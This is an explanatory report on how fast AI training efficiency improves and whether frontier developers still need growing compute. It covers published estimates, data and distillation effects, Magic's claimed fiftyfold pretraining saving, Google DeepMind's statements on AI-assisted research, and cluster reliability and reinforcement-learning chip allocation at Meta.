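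The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months for the computing power needed, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a reduction of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for almost the same range, 2 to 6. Later work with updated data raised the upper end to 64.

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods and data at any given date, but some have better ones than others. Developers with the most chips may also have the best methods, so the formula can attribute the effect of one to the other. Researcher Parker Whitfill found that the true rate could be much faster than the estimate or much slower, perhaps by as much as nine times. Ho and colleagues also could not separate the effects of better algorithms and better data, because both reduce the number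 of tokens a model needs.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a simpler formula and measured ability on many benchmarks instead of loss:

ability = k × log(compute) + q

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute, and q is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The researchers first estimated k from only 12 of Meta's Llama models, which had been trained in similar ways with different amounts of compute. They then calculated q for every other model and found that it rose sixfold a year. Most of the uncertainty in that figure comes from the estimate of k.

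Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that better algorithms and data cut the computing power needed tenfold a year. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this figure includes gains from post-training, including the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models. Ho stressed that his guess might change from day to day, because developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend.

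*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and got a much lower figure, about 2.5-fold a year. It gives the most weight to the compute needed to run a model at a given score, rather than the compute needed to train one.

| Estimate | Models covered | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Formula | About 3× (1.8–6.3×) | Treats all developers as equally good |
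| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 2025 | Formula | 6× (2–50×) | Relies on 12 Llama models for one step |
| December 2025 analysis | 2023–2025 | Lines | 16× or almost 60× | Two to eight models per line |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Review of earlier estimates | Judgement | 10× (2–50×) | Little data on post-training |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | Weighted average | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | Mainly about running models |

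The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some cover 95% of the probability and Epoch AI's covers 80%. Still, nearly every estimate is compatible with a gain of three- to sixfold a year, and none supports a rate close to zero. The higher figures come mostly from recent models and include at least some post-training. Progress may have sped up, or the newer studies may just count more of it.

The disagreement matters for forecasts. Tadepalli modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips. They could in 49% of simulations, which covered the published range for each input. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

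### Old networks against new ones

Ho and colleagues calculated that, at their estimated rate, better methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute, but no pair of models in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to identify which inventions could have produced the gain.

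Researchers trained small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) or the way the model keeps track of word order. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

The team also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. If the gains from the separate changes multiplied together, the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. The team measured a gain of only 7.9 times, because some of the improvements overlap.

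Published estimates put the gains from inventions the team did not test at about twofold for mixture of experts, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team's explanation is that some methods help more as models get larger. To test this, they trained transformers (1.6 to 29 million parameters) and LSTMs (1.6 to 20.5 million) on web text. After they subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9, the transformers' remaining loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.093. For LSTMs, the exponent was −0.067, so their loss fell more slowly as compute increased.

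To reach the same loss as a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match a transformer trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 29 times as much. At this rate, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold each time its compute grows tenfold. Early transformers without the later refinements had almost the same scaling exponent as modern ones, which suggests that the refinements help about equally at every scale.

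The 2022 correction to the scaling laws, which balanced model size and data better, also helps more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues worked out this gain from the published formulas instead of by experiment. They then extended all their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
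| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. By this analysis, two old inventions whose benefit grew as developers used more compute explain much of what looked like a steady stream of new ones.

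The weak point is the extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusions about frontier models go about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. A small error in the exponents becomes a large one over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. LSTMs may also scale better than these experiments suggest, because researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs.

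The total has changed a lot between versions of the paper. The first version had gaps of 6.3 and 26 at the two compute levels and a total of over 20,000, close to the figure Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. The version they presented at ICML in 2026 had a total of 6,930, and the latest has 3,360. The share due to scale-dependent methods stayed close to 90%, so that finding is more reliable than any of the totals.

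The share could be even larger if the gain from mixture of experts, another major invention, also depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain grew with scale. One found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain.

A developer with little compute has therefore seen much slower progress. Forethought calculates from the figures in the paper's first version that the gain at a fixed 10^18 FLOP was 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, which a small developer can make only once.

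The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer each year without inventing anything new. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, assuming that the benefit of mixture of experts doesn't depend on scale. Both results are correct, but the 63% annual gain comes entirely from training larger models with the same methods.

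This problem mainly affects studies that compare models many years apart. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. In that time, compute doesn't grow enough for old inventions to inflate the result much. So the companies' internal figures, few of which are available, could be more accurate than the public estimates.

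### How much comes from better data

Methods whose benefits depend on scale can't easily explain the most recent gains, because models have improved a lot in periods when their training compute barely grew. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, are both transformers. Tenfold progress a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, and the differences in design seem far too small to explain that.

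*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself and the 2022 correction, have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or only about 30% a year. As a check, the essay looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, roughly 600 times as much. The essay attributes sixfold of this drop to cheaper hardware, fivefold to better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to software that makes better use of the chips, and eightfold to better data, though these figures are guesses chosen to fit the total and were not measured.

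*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published way of building and training a model and one public dataset. They trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

At the largest compute budget, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave the same improvement as using 12 times more compute. The corresponding change in training methods was equivalent to 3.7 times more. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole web, filtered by a program trained to pick out pages that would improve a model.

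When Patel and Han changed both the data and the methods, efficiency rose about 15-fold over six years, less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7. The combined gain equals 1.57-fold a year, well below Ho and colleagues' threefold. This is partly because the experiments were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and the datasets contained little text written by models.

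The experiments are also weak evidence of how much better methods help at the frontier. Many inventions make it possible to use more compute by preventing large training runs from failing or running out of memory. Small runs don't have these problems, so they don't benefit. Filtering data, by contrast, may help small models most, because they have to be selective about what they learn, while large models can also learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute, but with enough compute the best choice was not to filter.

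Benchmarks add another complication because developers can choose training data that resembles the tests. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Qwen3, which was also trained on large amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 is much better at those tasks. Llama 2 may well be better at recalling obscure web text, such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't test that. Millidge objects to the term "algorithmic progress" because people use it for all gains that compute doesn't explain, including those from better data.

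Some of the apparent gain therefore comes from devoting the same amount of training to more useful subjects. This benefits people who want help with mathematics or code, but a rate of progress measured on benchmarks in those subjects will overstate progress in subjects that developers neglect.

### Learning from a stronger model

Some of the best training data comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% as much compute to train.

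That saving doesn't count the computing power used to train the larger model. Leaving it out is reasonable when estimating how much computing power a second developer needs to catch up, since the larger model already exists. But distillation can't explain how the first developer reached that level, unless that developer distilled from a stronger unreleased model of its own.

Distillation helps explain why followers catch up so fast, but it probably doesn't explain all of the measured progress. Some researchers tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast rates of progress, but they could not exclude them reliably because developers often don't say whether a model learned from another. Ho leaned towards data as the main cause but was not convinced that the numbers supported this.

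### Magic's fiftyfold saving

In September 2026, Magic, a small company that develops models for programming and AI research, reported a much larger gain than most of these estimates would predict. It had pretrained a model that matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro (the model after pretraining but before post-training) with about one-fiftieth of the compute. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the run took about half of GPT-3's compute, or roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and cost about $500,000 on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and produced a model that did better than every open base model Magic tested.

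Magic compared how well the models predicted text they had not trained on, measured in bits per byte, the number of bits a model would need to store each byte of the text. A lower figure means better predictions. Magic chose this measure over loss per token because models cut text into tokens of different lengths, which would make a per-token comparison unfair. On private code, V4 Pro needed 0.202 bits per byte. Magic fitted a scaling law to its own models, used it to estimate the compute they would need to reach the same figure, and divided V4 Pro's training compute by that estimate.

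The test texts were Magic's own code and code it had bought from other start-ups, recent research papers with few citations, and step-by-step solutions to private mathematics problems. Magic removed any document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data. The table shows how many times more compute each of the other models had used than Magic's method would need for the same result:

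| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 31× | 47× |
| Mathematics solutions | 127× | 58× | 15× |
| Computer science papers | 120× | 108× | 69× |
| Physics papers | 29× | 29× | 24× |
| Mathematics papers | 21× | 16× | 22× |

The advantage depends heavily on the subject and the comparison model. On mathematics solutions, it is 127-fold against V4 Pro but only 15-fold against Nemotron 3 Ultra, which predicted those solutions best among the open models. Kimi K3 wrote the solutions, so a model trained on more machine-written mathematics would probably predict them better.

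Magic also chose its training data to suit programming and AI research. It gave low priority to local news, sport and facts about well-known people, and it tracked world knowledge and law separately to see how much performance this choice lost. DeepSeek built V4 Pro as a general model and used part of its compute to train it on such subjects. The fiftyfold advantage therefore applies to the fields Magic prioritised, and a general model trained with the same methods would probably show a smaller one.

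Even so, a different choice of subjects is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Magic was 16 to 22 times as efficient on mathematics papers, its weakest result among the four kinds of research paper it reported. It attributes the gain to tens of changes to the model's design, the optimizer, the training objective and the data, but hasn't published how much each contributed. Magic also found that many ideas that improve tiny models do nothing for large ones, which fits the evidence that a method's value depends on scale.

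The tests cover only pretraining, so they can't show how much compute a finished product of the same quality would take.

Magic's result shows that two developers can differ widely in efficiency at the same time, whereas the formula of Ho and colleagues assumes they do not. Magic estimates that efficiency rose 2.5-fold from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, a year later, and 3.3-fold from Kimi K2 to Meta's Muse Spark. Those gains are close to the older estimates of about threefold a year, while Magic's own advantage over Kimi K2 on code is 31-fold.

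## If training gets more efficient, is more computing power still needed?

Magic used its efficient methods both to match an existing model cheaply and to train a larger, better one. Whether developers still need more compute depends on whether they want to match an existing ability, keep up with the best models, test new methods or serve more users.

Developers don't need more computing power to match an existing ability. Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP to train and efficiency improves threefold a year. An equally good model would take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later, 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 4 × 10^23 after five. A developer willing to wait can train it with the chips it already has.

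### The arithmetic of effective compute

Better models need more effective compute, the product of training compute and efficiency. If training compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor e, a thousandfold gain takes

years = ln 1000 / ln(c × e)

A thousandfold gain in effective compute is equivalent to about one and a half successive hundredfold steps like those between the early GPT generations. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the thousandfold gain takes ln(1,000)/ln(15) = 2.6 years. If the developer keeps its training compute constant, efficiency alone takes 6.3 years to produce the same gain.

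| Efficiency gain per year | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute frozen | Compute frozen, some gains depend on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 14 years |
| 10× | 1.8 years | 3.0 years | 4.1 years |

Freezing compute slows progress a lot but doesn't stop it. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute accounts for 59% of the gain if training efficiency improves threefold a year, and 41% if it improves tenfold. Published estimates cover both rates, so it isn't clear whether compute or efficiency has contributed more.

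The last column accounts for methods that help more as models get larger. In the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that effect alone raises measured efficiency about 1.84-fold a year, without any new methods. Of a measured threefold annual gain, only 3/1.84 = 1.63-fold would then come from new methods and data. A developer whose compute stayed fixed would get only that 1.63-fold gain each year and would need 14 years to reach a thousandfold gain.

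Fourteen years is probably too pessimistic. The 2.4-fold figure comes from models far below frontier size, and the efficiency gaps between modern transformers don't widen with scale as the gap between transformers and LSTMs did. Epoch AI thinks improved data is a better explanation for recent progress than scale-dependent methods, and that better reinforcement learning environments alone might bring fast gains. But better data might also help large models more than small ones. If so, freezing compute would lose part of that gain too.

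### The case that efficiency is enough

The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released V3, the model on which it built its reasoning model R1. Pretraining V3 took about 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6 million at $2.25 an hour, the price Denain and Wu assumed for the same type of chip. R1 followed in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and came close to o1 with less training compute.

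Many small models now match much larger, older ones. For example, gpt-oss-20b matches GPT-3. The leading models have also improved without much larger training runs. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year although training compute barely grew, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

The best models also don't seem to be getting much bigger. According to the Cyprus Mail, the market research firm Omdia found that the number of parameters in frontier models grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021, but only about 5% a year since then. A sceptic can reasonably conclude from all this that the industry is buying chips out of habit, and that a company with good researchers could do without most of them.

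DeepSeek's example is the easiest to answer. The $6 million covered one pretraining run, not staff or failed experiments. DeepSeek was also using an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work. If it trained partly on the output of stronger models (distillation), which Epoch AI considers likely to have helped, it relied on models that others had paid to develop. Epoch AI also cites researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation is only part of the reason Chinese companies have kept close to American ones. Even without distillation, efficiency gains of several-fold a year would make R1 less surprising. DeepSeek has since built larger models, including V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion.

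Models improved in 2025 with little growth in training compute, but overall compute still grew substantially. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute nearly doubled that year, and the electrical power of its computing capacity roughly tripled. Final training runs stayed small, while the new chips went to experiments, synthetic data and customer use. This is evidence against the view that only larger runs bring progress, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have made the same progress without the new chips.

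Omdia's figure is a poor guide to compute, because compute depends on both a model's size and the number of tokens it is trained on. Kimi K2 uses less than a fifth as many parameters per token as GPT-3 but trained on about 50 times as many tokens, so its pretraining took about nine times as much compute.

More data can't explain the whole difference, though. If the models with the most compute had grown by only 5% a year while their compute grew fivefold a year, their training data would have had to grow about 4.8-fold a year, reaching hundreds of trillions of tokens by 2026. One of the largest disclosed datasets has 40 trillion. Reinforcement learning accounts for some of the gap, but Omdia's sample probably also misses some of the largest models, since several leading developers keep their models' sizes secret.

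Omdia doesn't think the slowdown means less demand for hardware. Its analyst Alexander Harrowell attributes the slowdown largely to agents, which get some of their performance from tools that run on ordinary processors instead of more expensive AI chips. He expects data centres to move towards one ordinary processor for each AI chip. Agents also need longer contexts, which use more memory and put more load on the network.

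### Keeping up with the best

A developer that wants one of the best models has to match rivals who have both efficient methods and growing compute. Suppose two developers start with the same effective compute and both become three times more efficient each year, but one freezes its training compute while the other's grows fivefold annually. After two years, the first has 9 times its original effective compute and the second has 225 times. The second reached the 9-fold level after about ten months, so the first is about 14 months behind. If both became ten times more efficient each year instead, the first would be about ten months behind after two years.

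A delay of that length may be acceptable to a company selling cheap models for routine work, but it is long at the frontier, where METR's time horizons have recently been doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model 14 months behind would manage tasks only about a sixteenth as long.

Some statistical evidence supports the view that leading developers need scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) attributes 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold among the frontier models in its data. It measures performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-like MMLU. Methods matter more further from the frontier. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others.

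The 80–90% is much higher than the 41–59% in the arithmetic above. Compute and methods have both improved over time, which makes it hard for any statistical model to separate their contributions. Some of the gain attributed to compute may have come from methods that all developers adopted at about the same time. A single benchmark of exam questions is also a narrow measure of what frontier models do now.

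More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, as Grok 4 showed. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Frontier developers seem to need good methods to avoid wasting their chips, and enough chips to keep up with rivals whose methods are equally good.

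### Finding better methods and serving users

Developers find more efficient methods through experiments, which also take compute. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so developers have to test it at close to full size. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments can also miss ideas that work only on larger models. According to Epoch AI, training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very valuable with models the size of GPT-4.

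The frozen-compute columns in the table are optimistic in one respect. They are based on efficiency improving at its usual rate, which was measured over years when developers had more and more compute for experiments. Freezing the compute for the final training run while experiments keep growing would slow progress less than freezing all compute.

Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, so making them ten times cheaper would have cut that spending by only about 9%.

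Serving users is a separate problem, because a model that takes little computing power to train can still take a lot to run. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but Argon wrote an average of 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000, a difference that could not be inferred from how efficiently either was trained.

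Developers also find savings in running models. In Google's programming tool Antigravity, one model can plan and review the work while a cheaper one writes and tests the code. Google says this uses 24% less of a customer's quota and finishes 19% faster, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). If the quota tracks computing power and demand for tokens keeps growing tenfold a year, a 24% saving offsets about six weeks of growth.

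### What Google DeepMind says about its own progress

Google caught up quickly and has given two explanations for it. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and put its chance of returning to the state of the art at zero. In *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking*, SemiAnalysis blamed Google's decision to sell enormous amounts of compute to Gemini's competitors on long contracts instead of keeping it for DeepMind. By the end of September, Google's Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous model of the same class.

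In October, Google DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score on the company's internal capability index to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

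On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two accounts differ in emphasis but may both be true. AI can do a lot of the work on a new model without yet speeding up progress beyond the old trend. A company also has some reason to play down self-improvement in a safety report and to play it up in an interview after a comeback. The gains that DeepTech cites from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses Gemini to search for better algorithms, are modest overall. AlphaEvolve freed about 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also sped up one matrix operation in Gemini by 23%, which shortened training by about 1%. If efficiency improves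 three- to tenfold a year, that 1% equals two or three days of progress.

Neither explanation suggests that Google needs less compute. Kavukcuoglu told an interviewer that AI agents now control part of the compute for Gemini research and use it to run their own experiments, and he expects their share to grow. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. In July it said it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Google is using its more efficient methods in larger runs, as Magic did on a far smaller budget.

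Automated research could eventually weaken the link between progress and chips. Economists of AI measure the returns to research with a number r, where each doubling of all research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI systems that do research could speed up their own improvement indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Many are based on efficiency improving only threefold a year, so a faster rate would raise them. They also attribute to research some gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting this would lower them.

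Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent runaway self-improvement, but he sees about a 15% chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year. Kavukcuoglu says it is unknown whether self-improvement will keep accelerating or run into diminishing returns. He has not yet seen AI make a discovery on the scale of the transformer, rather than refine what exists.

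### What would tell the two positions apart

The cleanest test would be for a developer to keep all its compute flat for two years, including what it uses for experiments, while its rivals' compute kept growing. If compute still matters as much as the arithmetic implies, that developer should end up about 10 to 14 months behind, or further if its experiments suffered. If it still had one of the best models, and had not trained on a stronger model's output, the case for ever more chips would be much weaker. No leading developer has tried this, and none is likely to.

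A more practical test would only require companies to disclose how much compute they used. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the pretraining loss of successive models, but not the compute used to train each one. With the compute figures, outsiders could compare models of different ages trained with the same compute, and see how much the loss fell without any extra. They could also compare models of the same age trained with different amounts. If the loss fell mostly between models of equal compute, efficiency would account for most of the improvement in pretraining. A similar comparison for reinforcement learning would need scores on tasks instead of loss.

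## What kind of data centre does this training need?

Pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) make different demands on a data centre. In pretraining, tens of thousands of chips run in sync and exchange results after every batch of text, so one fault can stop them all. In RL, a large share of the chips generate attempts at tasks while the others use finished attempts to update the model. Meta has used one cluster, Prometheus, for both and has published figures on how well it worked.

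### Why one fault can stop a pretraining run

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so developers split each copy across a group of chips. They also run many copies side by side and give each a different part of the batch, a method known as data parallelism. When every copy has finished, the chips combine the adjustments they have calculated, and all the copies continue with the same updated parameters. If one copy stops, the others normally have to wait.

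To limit the damage, the software regularly saves the state of the run, which engineers call a checkpoint. After a fault, it swaps in a replacement for the broken part, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, modelled this for a Meta cluster of 73,728 chips. They assumed a checkpoint every 250 seconds, one minute to detect a fault and six minutes to restart. On average a fault comes halfway between two checkpoints, so each one costs

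125 + 60 + 360 = 545 seconds

or about nine minutes, for every chip in the job. A small job can easily afford this. But a job with ten times as many chips has about ten times as many faults, and each of them stops ten times as many chips.

### Meta's Prometheus

Meta is building Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, on a site that handled ordinary web traffic two years ago. The cluster has hundreds of thousands of AI chips in several buildings, and Meta plans to reach about a million. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the extra network layer that connects chips in different data centres and regions. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the first phase of the cluster.

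During those runs, the cluster averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, according to Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*. Dividing that figure by the number of chips in a job gives the time between interruptions. The last column assumes that each one costs the nine minutes from Quirk and colleagues' model:

| Chips in one job | Time between interruptions | Time lost |
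|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5.9 hours | 3% |
| 47,000 | 1 hour | 15% |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes | 32% |

With a million chips in one job, an interruption would come every three minutes, before the job had restarted from the previous one.

Individual chips are not much more reliable than they were two years ago. According to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, Meta had 419 failures in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about 51,000 GPU-hours per failure. That is slightly more than Prometheus averaged with Muse Wonder. Meta has since raised Prometheus's average to more than 54,000, partly by fixing firmware, and each of the newer chips does more work in an hour.

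Prometheus was far less reliable at first. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026) reports about 1,000 initial interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips, or one every 190 GPU-hours. Meta cut this by 99% in a year, to about 11 a day, and is aiming for two. The current rate doesn't match the figure of 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption, which would mean only four a day, so the two figures may cover different periods or kinds of fault.

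Meta also reports that goodput, the share of a cluster's time spent on useful training rather than lost to faults and restarts, was more than 85% in pretraining and more than 90% in RL. At 85%, a 100-day pretraining run would lose 15 days. Chips also run below their peak speed while they are training, which goodput doesn't measure. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for an H100, a chip with 85% goodput would average about a third of its peak speed over the whole run.

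The figure for RL is probably higher because of how RL divides the work. If a chip fails while generating an attempt, the cluster loses that attempt or has to resume it elsewhere, but the other chips can carry on.

### Why Meta keeps spare chips in every rack

Prometheus uses NVIDIA systems of 72 chips whose connections are fast enough for them to act as one large chip. At any time, 64 of the chips are working and the other eight (11%) are idle spares. Quirk and colleagues' calculations support keeping this many spares.

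The 72 chips in a rack sit in pairs on 36 trays. If the job used all 72, one broken tray would take out the whole rack, because the software divides the model among a fixed number of chips. Quirk and colleagues assumed that each tray fails once every 20,000 hours and takes a day to repair. A rack would then have a broken tray about 4% of the time, so around 44 racks in a cluster of 1,024 would be out of action at any moment. Meta would have to keep 8.6% of the cluster in reserve as whole racks.

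With eight spares, four trays can fail before a rack drops out, and the reserve of whole racks shrinks to 1.4%. This leaves more chips idle in total, but the 64 working chips can use the power the spares leave unused to run 3.4% faster. Overall, the cluster gets about 2% more work done. Smaller groups of 18 chips would need even fewer spares, but the model would run about 14% slower because more of its traffic would use the slower network between groups.

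A simulation matched these calculations to within 1%, but it used the same assumptions, so it checks the mathematics and not the failure rates. Meta's 85% seems to refer only to the working chips. If so, all the chips, including spares, spent about 76% of their time on useful training.

ServerNews reports that a fault at Meta now usually affects only one copy of the model, while the other copies repeat the step and continue. Developers can also keep checkpoints in the memory of other chips, so that a replacement chip doesn't have to load them from storage. Google DeepMind used a similar method for Gemini, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*.

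Lee, Chen and colleagues, in *SPARe*, are less confident about existing methods. They warn that restarts can take up most of the training time on more than 100,000 chips. They propose giving several groups of chips the same data, so that training can continue when one group fails. But both sides expect very large runs to depend on avoiding full restarts.

Some faults come from the connections between chips. Prometheus has more than 600,000 of these links within its racks, and even a slightly weak signal can make a link reset repeatedly. Meta monitors the links constantly and stress-tests racks before using them. Large jobs also strain the power supply, because tens of thousands of chips start and stop together. During Llama 3's training, the resulting swings in power use reached tens of megawatts.

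### How RL divides the chips

The simplest RL system uses the same chips first to generate attempts and then to adjust the model. Because attempts vary so much in length, chips that finish early have to wait for the slowest one.

Newer systems are asynchronous, meaning both jobs run at once on separate chips. The generators write attempts while the trainers adjust the model using finished attempts. The trainers then send the new parameters to the generators.

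Splitting the chips into two groups saves time by reducing waiting and by allowing each group to be arranged to suit its job. The split alone doesn't save time. Suppose 1,000 chips take 60 seconds to write a batch of attempts and 40 seconds to train on it, or 100 seconds in total. If 600 chips write while the other 400 train, each job takes 100 seconds, so the system still completes one batch every 100 seconds.

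*LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system built at Meta, shows why the arrangement matters. Trainers need memory for the parameters, the corrections to them and the optimizer's records, about four times as much as the parameters alone. Generators need only the parameters and the stored results for the text so far. If the same chips do both jobs, they have to hold all of this, so the developer must spread each copy of the model over more chips, which then spend more time exchanging data. The team measured the time per step for a model with 405 billion parameters on 1,024 H100s:

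| Arrangement | Chips per copy, writing | Chips per copy, training | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chips for both jobs | 64 | 64 | 635.8 |
| Separate chips | 32 | 32 | 240.8 |
| Separate chips | 16 | 16 | 100.5 |
| Separate chips, 8-bit numbers for writing | 8 | 16 | 59.5 |

In the last row, the parameters take up about 405 gigabytes in the generators, so a copy fits on eight H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Those eight chips are normally in one server, where connections are fastest.

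The full improvement is 10.7-fold, but much of it comes from the number format and the smaller groups. The results for smaller models are a better guide to the gain from asynchrony. With eight chips per copy in both systems, separating the jobs made steps 1.8 times faster for a model with 8 billion parameters and 3.1 times faster for one with 70 billion. These figures still include some benefit from writing more attempts at once. The comparison system also resembled DeepSpeed-Chat, a design from 2023, so the advantage over a newer design would probably be smaller.

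The drawback is that the trainers learn from the work of a slightly older version of the model, as with Moonshot's paused attempts. *LlamaRL* corrects for this using the ratio of each token's probability under the new version to its probability under the old one, capped at a fixed limit. Training was sometimes unstable without this correction. The corrected asynchronous system did about as well on mathematics tests as the one that took turns, but the team compared them only with the 8-billion-parameter model.

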